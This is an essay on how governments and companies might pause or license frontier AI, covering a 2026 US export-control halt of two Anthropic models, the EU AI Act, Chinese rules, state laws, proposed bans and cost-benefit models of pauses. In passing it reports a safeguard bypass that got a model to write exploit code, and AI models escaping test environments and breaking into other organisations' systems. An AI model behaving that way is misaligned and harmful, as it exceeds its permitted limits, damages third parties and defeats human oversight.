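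Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies can restrain themselves at all. In reply to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, he argues that banks listen to examiners because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale.

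Karpf's point about penalties is convincing, but the record of 2026 doesn't support complete cynicism. Companies can act within days, while Congress has yet to pass a licensing law, and Anthropic apparently lost much of its lead by delaying Mythos. But we can learn little from these decisions about what a company would do if a pause had to last a year and its rivals refused to join. In February Anthropic declined to promise a pause under those conditions, and its reasons would apply to most of its competitors. A government that wants such a pause will therefore have to require it. Amodei seems to agree, at least in part, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

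Anthropic faces a small test in January 2027. It has to decide whether its security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to begin, and it has promised to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If Anthropic published its criteria for restarting before applying them, outsiders could at least judge whether it had followed them.

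## Which governments can already stop a model?

The United States, the European Union and China can each stop a model from reaching users today, although none has a law that explicitly licenses frontier developers.

| Government | Legal basis | What triggers the power | What it can stop | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export-control law | Officials decide that foreign access is a security risk. | Access by foreigners, which in practice meant everyone | Two Anthropic models, from 12 June to 1 July 2026 |
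| European Union | AI Act | A developer breaches its duties, or a model poses a serious risk. | Sale in the EU | Requests for information only |
| China | 2023 rules on generative AI services | A company wants to launch a public service that could influence opinion. | The launch | Routine |

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos could attack computer systems. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), asks the director of the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners with officials.

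Taking part is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, a developer that agreed to the framework would restrict internal use by limiting its own employees' access to the model, keeping it in a high-security environment and logging everyone who used it.

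It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That is an odd gap in a security review, because nobody can recall them.

### How Anthropic lost two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

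Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, including foreigners who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter didn't mention Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

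The letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic understood the real worry to be Amazon's discovery, which the two sides described differently. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said the method made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

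Anthropic's technical account has more public support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing the company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such evaluations. According to Anthropic, however, researchers from that centre tested the old and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order, but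 the government has published nothing that would settle the matter.

Sacks's other complaint is harder to dismiss because Anthropic did find a fix. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

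The halt looked like a conditional pause, since it ended once Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made commitments. But the first letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to find out through negotiations what would satisfy the government.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets it tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get it. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and Kessler confirmed that it doesn't need other departments' approval.

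The main doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user gets only the answers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power.

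The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly exclude finished programs, even though programmers can work backwards from them to something like the source code.

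The order was also much broader than its stated legal basis. The military-intelligence rule applies to a list of countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. Legion LegalTech, an American customer whose employees in Canada lost access, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, but noted that the clearest reading would cover only the weights. A control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers rather than ordinary users, and some of those researchers might be needed to repair the fault.

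Until a court rules, the department can probably do this again. A developer that thinks the order is unlawful must either obey it and lose sales, or ignore it and risk the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" that Lutnick threatened in his letter. The FRONTIER Act would close this route only when the government's reason was an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Conner argued in Lawfare in October that the United States now has a de facto licensing system, and *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes his case at more length. He argues that the executive branch now decides what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but no developer can treat a government request as optional after what happened to Anthropic.

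The best evidence for this is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, the company gave the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Officials have also described their role as one of approval. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company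 that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute have reached similar conclusions. When Trump signed the order, a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation predicted in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that it would become an involuntary preapproval regime.

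Just Security took the opposite view in June, arguing that courts would immediately block any permit system without a basis in statute. That may be true of a formal system, but the administration hasn't needed one. It can send a letter to a single company, and the company may comply long before a judge hears the case.

The case of Larkfield, the fictional developer, shows how the framework differs from licensing. Larkfield could release its new model tomorrow without telling anyone and break no federal licensing law. It could also avoid the framework by publishing the model's weights. If it did apply for review, it would have no published standard to meet, no deadline for an answer and no appeal against a refusal.

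Legally, this is a power to issue stop orders, and companies ask permission first to try to avoid one. Conner is right about its effect on the leading closed models in the summer of 2026. But the arrangement protects the public less than a licence would, because a developer willing to take the risk can release a model without permission and dispute any order afterwards. It also gives developers less security than a licence would. If Reuters's source is correct, the government approved Fable, then stopped it after only three days on sale.

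It is hard to know how the system has worked since July. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have quietly delayed other models, or whether any company has ignored a request without being punished.

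The voluntary accord between the administration and six companies gives officials no new power to hold back a model. CNA reported that the signatories committed at a meeting on 3 December to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Cato objects that nobody has said which agency judges whether companies keep such commitments, or what counts as breaking them.

### The European Union

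The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models but doesn't require them to get approval before a launch. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. Larkfield's new model is far above that threshold, and even the model from Pinmoor, the efficient start-up, exceeds it.

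Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If the Commission suspects a failure, the Act gives it these powers:

1. It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
2. It can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers aren't enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer may have to provide access to the source code (Article 92).
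3. It can ask the developer to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding (Article 93).
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The Act calls the third step a request, but it is close to an order because a developer that refuses risks the fine. For Larkfield, which earned $6 billion last year, a 3% fine would be $180 million. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order would reach that sum in 18 days.

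Article 93 requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could withdraw a model without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. This is a much lower bar than the American bills set. But restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a product on the market, so the Commission would have trouble using them to stop Larkfield from training a model or using it internally.

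So far the Commission has used only the first power. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been of their models breaking into other organisations' systems, whether these had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The replies arrived on 24 November.

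Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or possibly January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was officially still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

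Any case would test how far the Act applies to a developer's internal work. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing this in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the breaches happened during tests. But the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption is probably a better defence for a model not yet on the market, such as the unreleased one in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, than for one already on sale.

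### China

China comes closest to requiring a licence for release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most chatbots could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the results with the authorities. Although the law calls this a filing, in practice officials test the service themselves, and the provider can't properly launch it until they accept the filing. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market group, describes this as veto power over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say.

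The assessment is mostly about content. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical standard from February 2024, lists 31 risks, including threats to the political system, discrimination, and violations of privacy and commercial rights. The provider must check its training data for illegal material and test the model's answers. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

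These pass marks would be far too low for catastrophic risk. A model could meet the 95% mark and still answer one in 20 requests for help with a weapon. Under the standard, providers should watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make a biological weapon, but it includes no specific test for any of these.

The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese Larkfield could therefore train its model and use it to build a successor without filing anything. China does require approval at release, but mainly to control what people read.

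### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and none of them requires a licence.

| Law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
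| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The Illinois audit is the first that any state has required of these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A bad report wouldn't keep a model off the market.

Larkfield could comply with all three laws and still release its model next month, even though its virus tests were inconclusive. It would have to publish its framework, including its careless threshold for the virus trial. Critics could then publicly attack that threshold, but no state official could use these laws to block the release. If Larkfield broke its promises, it could be fined up to $1 million in California, and the same for a first violation in New York, an amount the company earns in about an hour and a half.

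The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban. Even the earlier version would have let developers judge the risk first and release a model without prior approval.

### A lawsuit to halt development

A court could in theory block a model's development, which the state laws don't do. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

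California's unfair competition law lets judges order a company to stop an unfair practice. Without a new statute, such an order could halt training itself, which the Commission probably can't do.

But the burden of proof is on the nonprofits. Private plaintiffs under this law must first show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear most hasn't happened. The leaders' warnings are evidence of serious danger, but they don't show which present activity is unfair. A judge who agreed with the nonprofits would also have to decide, without an expert agency's help, which models were too advanced and what the companies must prove before resuming.

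## Should development stop until safety is shown?

People who want developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before they build or release it usually argue along these lines:

1. An advanced AI model could do vast and irreversible harm.
2. Compensation afterwards couldn't repair that harm.
3. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else.
4. The developer should therefore have to prove that the model is safe.
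5. If it can't, the work should stop.

Critics reject different steps, and some accept the first four but not the last.

### Could anyone undo the harm?

Human extinction would be irreversible, so the dispute over the first premise is about whether AI is at all likely to cause it. In a post quoted in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that the world has been lucky to avoid nuclear war and can't expect the same luck with AI that nobody controls.

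ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, objects that many of the worst risks "remain speculative" while the benefits of AI are already tangible. Hubinger's figure is indeed a personal judgement, since nobody can measure how often such an event happens, but a speculative risk can still be large. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* recounts that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. These incidents make a larger loss of control more plausible, although they did limited damage and provide little evidence about the chance of extinction.

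The argument doesn't depend on extinction, because even a disaster that humanity could recover from would be irreversible for the people it killed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience that included British MPs that there was a serious chance of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. His examples included coordinated sabotage of power grids or financial systems, which could kill millions of people.

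The second premise applies to money as well as lives. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, is worth $60 billion, and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion). But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $600 million. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the whole risk would therefore be worthwhile for the public but not for the owners.

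A government could make developers buy insurance, or threaten their executives with prison, so that they take more care. Both would help with moderate disasters. But large enough damage would bankrupt the insurer too, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay or prosecute. This supports requiring permission in advance for development that could cause the very largest harms, but it is a poor reason to require it when the developer could afford to pay for the harm.

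### Who should have to prove what?

The third premise is only partly true. Larkfield has the model, the test records and the staff who trained it, but an intelligence agency may know more about the people who would steal it, and a virologist more about the harm it could do. Some of the most important facts are probably unknown to everyone, including how the model would behave if it could escape human control.

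Sanders bases his argument on what developers don't know, rather than on what they hide. On a call with reporters, he said it was "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next, and that companies that admit they are losing control shouldn't make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A government can force developers to disclose dangers they know about, but disclosure won't help much with unknown dangers, which somebody has to research.

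Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to reveal any evidence it has, and to look for evidence if it has none. The developer is usually in the best position to look, because it can run experiments on the model that outsiders can't.

Casar defends the burden by comparing AI with other industries. He said that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. That is an exaggeration, since most software makers decide for themselves how much risk to take. His claim is much closer to the truth for medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which are the right comparison if the first premise is correct.

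One objection to the fourth step is that the officials who judge the proof would have a reason to keep asking for more evidence. Everyone would know who was at fault if they approved a model that caused a disaster, but if they refused one that would have helped to find a cancer drug, the patients who needed the drug would never find out. But developers have the opposite bias today, because they earn money from a release while other people bear most of the risk.

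Lawmakers can address part of this problem by setting the burden of proof separately from the standard of proof. They could require Larkfield to produce the evidence, but only enough to show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

### Does the work have to stop?

A developer that fails to show that its model is safe could often continue under restrictions. Larkfield, for example, might keep its model in an isolated data centre or offer it only to approved hospitals. ITIF wants safety research, testing and security work to go on alongside the development of more capable systems, partly through existing government programmes.

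Restrictions work well when the danger comes from customers. They are less convincing when the model itself might escape, because isolation then has to contain the model. OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face from a test environment that was supposed to contain it. A cautious authority could still allow small experiments while forbidding a training run that would produce a much more capable model. The fifth step is therefore easier to defend as a halt to the next increase in capability than as a halt to all work on a model.

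On today's evidence, a law that required developers to rule out misalignment would probably halt the whole frontier.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any other US bill, combining a pause, a licensing system and a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the main terms from the bill and its official summary.

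| Part | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Licensing | Any company that builds or sells such systems, which would need a charter from the department | It has no end date. |
| Ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | It is permanent. |

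The pause would start at once. Larkfield and Pinmoor, the efficient start-up, would both have to stop developing their models. Neither could get an exemption by presenting an excellent safety case, because there would be nobody to judge it.

Roll Call reported that, after the pause, a developer would submit its plans to the department before starting work and need final approval before releasing a model to the public. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

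Only the licensing requirement follows directly from the burden-of-proof argument. The pause depends on whether the government is ready, not on what a developer proves. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who liked AI could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. The sponsors could reply that a review is worthless without competent people to carry it out. That is a fair reason for a short pause but a weak one for a pause with no deadline.

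The argument for making the ban permanent also assumes either that no safety case for superintelligence could ever be good enough, or that people shouldn't want such a system even if it were safe. Not all of the bill's supporters go that far. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. But he defended the ban as an improvement "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

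The definition of superintelligence also became narrower during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or be easily modified to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that models already on sale met that definition. The sponsors' later announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

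The new wording is better, but it still doesn't specify which humans a model should be compared with. A model might beat an average adult in most domains but lose to the best specialist in nearly all of them. The department would have to choose the comparison, and the legality of a multibillion-dollar model could depend on that choice.

The bill would also act against earlier warning signs, called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Roll Call described this as a ban on systems with these characteristics. But according to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could sometimes keep a model by removing them. Superintelligence itself would have to be destroyed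 under the agency's supervision.

A company that broke the pause or the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reported that the prison terms would apply to certain decision-makers and outsiders who violated the law recklessly, and that the government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

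These penalties avoid a weakness of the FRONTIER Act's daily fines, which a very profitable developer might decide to pay. But these penalties are so severe that a court might hesitate to impose them when the violation was minor or the definition was unclear.

The bill was still in committee in November. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Some employees of leading AI companies endorse it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

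### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI, a campaign group that Mynet reports advised on the Sanders-Casar bill, sets out its own plan for American licensing in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The plan would turn the US AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023, into an independent regulator run by commissioners from both main parties. Fees from AI companies could fund it, as industry fees fund part of the FDA's work.

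The regulator would issue three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 operations per second | Tracking the hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | Declaring the purpose and the sector; automatic approval if the product closely resembles a licensed one and is no more capable |

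The compute licence would cover sites much smaller than the largest data centres. A site at the threshold of 10^17 operations per second would take a little over three years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. The low threshold would make it harder for a developer to avoid the training licence by splitting a run across several smaller sites.

Unlike the Sanders-Casar bill, the plan has no general pause at the start. Larkfield could apply for a licence as soon as the regulator opened, and its work would stop only if it couldn't get one. A separate board of experts could later order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application.

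ControlAI would also prohibit some systems even below the compute thresholds, including superintelligent systems and those that escape their designated environment. Developers would need a robust safety case for any capabilities of concern, although the document literally requires the opposite, evidently by mistake.

Developers would find it hardest to obey the prohibition on AI systems that "improve or develop other AI systems". Read literally, it would stop Larkfield's engineers from using a model to write code for the next one, which is ordinary work at frontier developers. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would only delay that use. The group wants this prohibition to keep AI development within human control, but a rule with that aim would have to distinguish a programming assistant from a system that does the research by itself.

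In Britain, ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. The ban would cover a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids having to choose which humans to compare the system with, but officials would have to judge, without letting a model try, whether it could defeat a government.

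The British government declined to support the bill, saying it wasn't the "right approach", but it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### Arguments for carrying on

Amodei accepts that AI is dangerous but opposes a general pause, partly because he expects great benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty. He also believes developers can build AI safely. In his view, the chance of disaster depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can see what they are doing, and whether it will hold them back when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

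He is right that these choices affect the risk, which is also the best argument for regulating them. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. That reverses the burden of proof, because work continues until the company itself is convinced of the danger. His proposed legislation would leave less to the company's judgement, because an agency could block a model whose safeguards were too weak.

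Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, prioritise institutional reform and resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on its capabilities, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

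Resilience means society can withstand an attack or accident and recover from it. A hospital that can keep working when its computers fail is safer whether an attacker uses Larkfield's model, a stolen copy or no AI at all. A licence protects the hospital only against models that the authority manages to control. Resilience also doesn't require officials to predict which model will be dangerous.

The limits of resilience are clearest for the harms in the first premise. Backup systems can reduce the damage from a cyberattack, but it is hard to see how a society could recover from permanently losing control of AI. Slow organisational change also offers little protection when a model can act without anyone adopting it, as in the Hugging Face breach. Resilience seems much more useful alongside a licence than in place of one, unless the worst harms are as unlikely as many critics of a halt believe.

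The Trump administration rejects a deliberate slowdown and has opposed the kind of regulator that would run a licensing system. According to Forkast, Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, co-hosted talks on the G20's Carolina Principles of September 2026, which advise governments to use existing rules for each sector rather than create new AI regulators. Trump told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described its development as a race with China. The administration has been less consistent in practice, since it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

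Existing regulators know their own sectors, so a medicines agency can judge a scan-reading AI system better than a new department could. But no sector's regulator has an obvious duty to prevent a developer from losing control of a general-purpose model it hasn't yet sold.

### What would a delay have to achieve?

Much of this dispute is about numbers. For example, if each month of delay deprives society of 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, then a catastrophe would be as bad as a delay of 1,000 months, or about 83 years.

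A six-month pause loses 6 units. If it reduces the probability of catastrophe by *r*, it saves 1,000 × *r* units on average. The pause is therefore worthwhile if *r* is greater than 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. For example, if the probability starts at 5%, the pause must reduce it to below 4.4%.

The result changes quickly with the inputs:

| Cost of each month | Cost of a catastrophe | Length of pause | The probability must fall by more than |
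|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6 months | 0.6 percentage points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6 months | 3 percentage points |
| 1 | 100 | 6 months | 6 percentage points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 6 months | 0.06 percentage points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 18 months | 1.8 percentage points |

The last row matters for the Sanders-Casar bill because the bill's pause has no fixed length. If the new department took 18 months to hire staff and write rules, the pause would have to reduce the risk three times as much as a six-month one.

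The starting probability matters too, because a pause can't remove more risk than there is. With a monthly cost of 1 unit and a catastrophe that costs 1,000, a six-month pause would have to do this:

| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Share of that risk the pause must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 6% |
| 3% | More than 20% |
| 1% | More than 60% |
| 0.5% | The pause can't pay, even if it removes all of the risk. |

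Two people who agree completely about the value of human life and the harm of delay could therefore disagree about the pause. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could support it even if it was likely to achieve very little, while someone who thinks the chance is 0.5% should oppose it even if it would work perfectly.

Opponents of a halt mostly dispute these inputs. ITIF thinks that delay is expensive and that the worst risks are speculative. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a way to make a disaster less damaging. Trump's view of AI as a race implies that the loss from delay could suddenly jump. If a pause let a rival overtake the United States and that added 200 units of loss, the total would be 206, and the pause would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 20.6 percentage points to be justified. This calculation does not account for how likely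 a rival is to overtake.

Amodei's position shows a problem with the calculation, which compares a pause only with doing nothing. A pause that cuts the risk by 1 percentage point saves 10 units at a cost of 6, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose outside testing and better security would cut the risk by 0.6 points, saving 6 units at a cost of 1. Choosing the pause instead would save only 4 more units and cost 5 more. The pause is better than doing nothing, but it is the wrong choice if somebody actually carries out the testing and security work.

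The formula also treats a catastrophe as just a very large loss, although a society can resume AI development after an unnecessary pause but can't reverse extinction. Waiting may therefore be worth more than the formula implies, if researchers are likely to learn something useful in the meantime. Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a new treatment arrives six months late, some patients who needed it will already have died.

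Counting extinction as a larger loss to reflect its finality doesn't solve the problem. If the loss were 1 billion units, a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 6 in a billion. Nobody can estimate so small a change, and a pause might just as easily increase the risk by the same amount. If the loss is set high enough, almost any guess about how a pause affects the risk could justify either starting one or forbidding it.

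A total also doesn't show who bears the losses. A patient with a year to live may lose everything from a year's delay and have little to fear from a disaster ten years away, while a healthy child is in nearly the opposite position. Two people could accept every number in the calculation and still disagree about whether a company may impose such a risk on others without their consent.

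## Would a pause reduce risk if research or other countries carried on?

A pause makes AI safer only if developers understand their models better by the end of it and no less careful developer has overtaken them. It could fail because chips and research methods keep improving, so that progress jumps when work resumes. The paused companies might also spend the time on something other than safety, or rivals might use it to catch up.

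Two economic models from November 2026 quantify these problems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three companies racing each other, while *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a leading country and a follower. Both cover the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this "takeoff period" would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, before counting any danger from a second country.

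### When work resumes

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has to stop training for a year. Chip makers keep selling chips, and researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods. After the year, Larkfield can start a much larger run than it had planned and get through several stages of progress at once. This build-up of unused potential is called an overhang.

In Gan's models, the computing power that companies own doubles every six months, whether or not they use it for research. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research speed doubles only once a year. Under the models' equations, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff shortens the remaining time from 18 months to about 11, so takeoff ends only about five months later than it would have without a pause. After a 36-month pause, the leading country needs less than four months to complete takeoff.

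The longer pause still makes a catastrophe much less likely in the models, because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime and protects every later system. But this result partly reflects the assumption that the danger of training a stronger system depends on how much capability it gains, not on how fast. In the models, faster progress even helps slightly, because dangerous systems are in use for fewer months. Someone who worries about overhang would say speed is itself dangerous, since a company that rushes through several generations in four months has little time to notice what went wrong in the first. The models leave this out, so they probably understate the problem.

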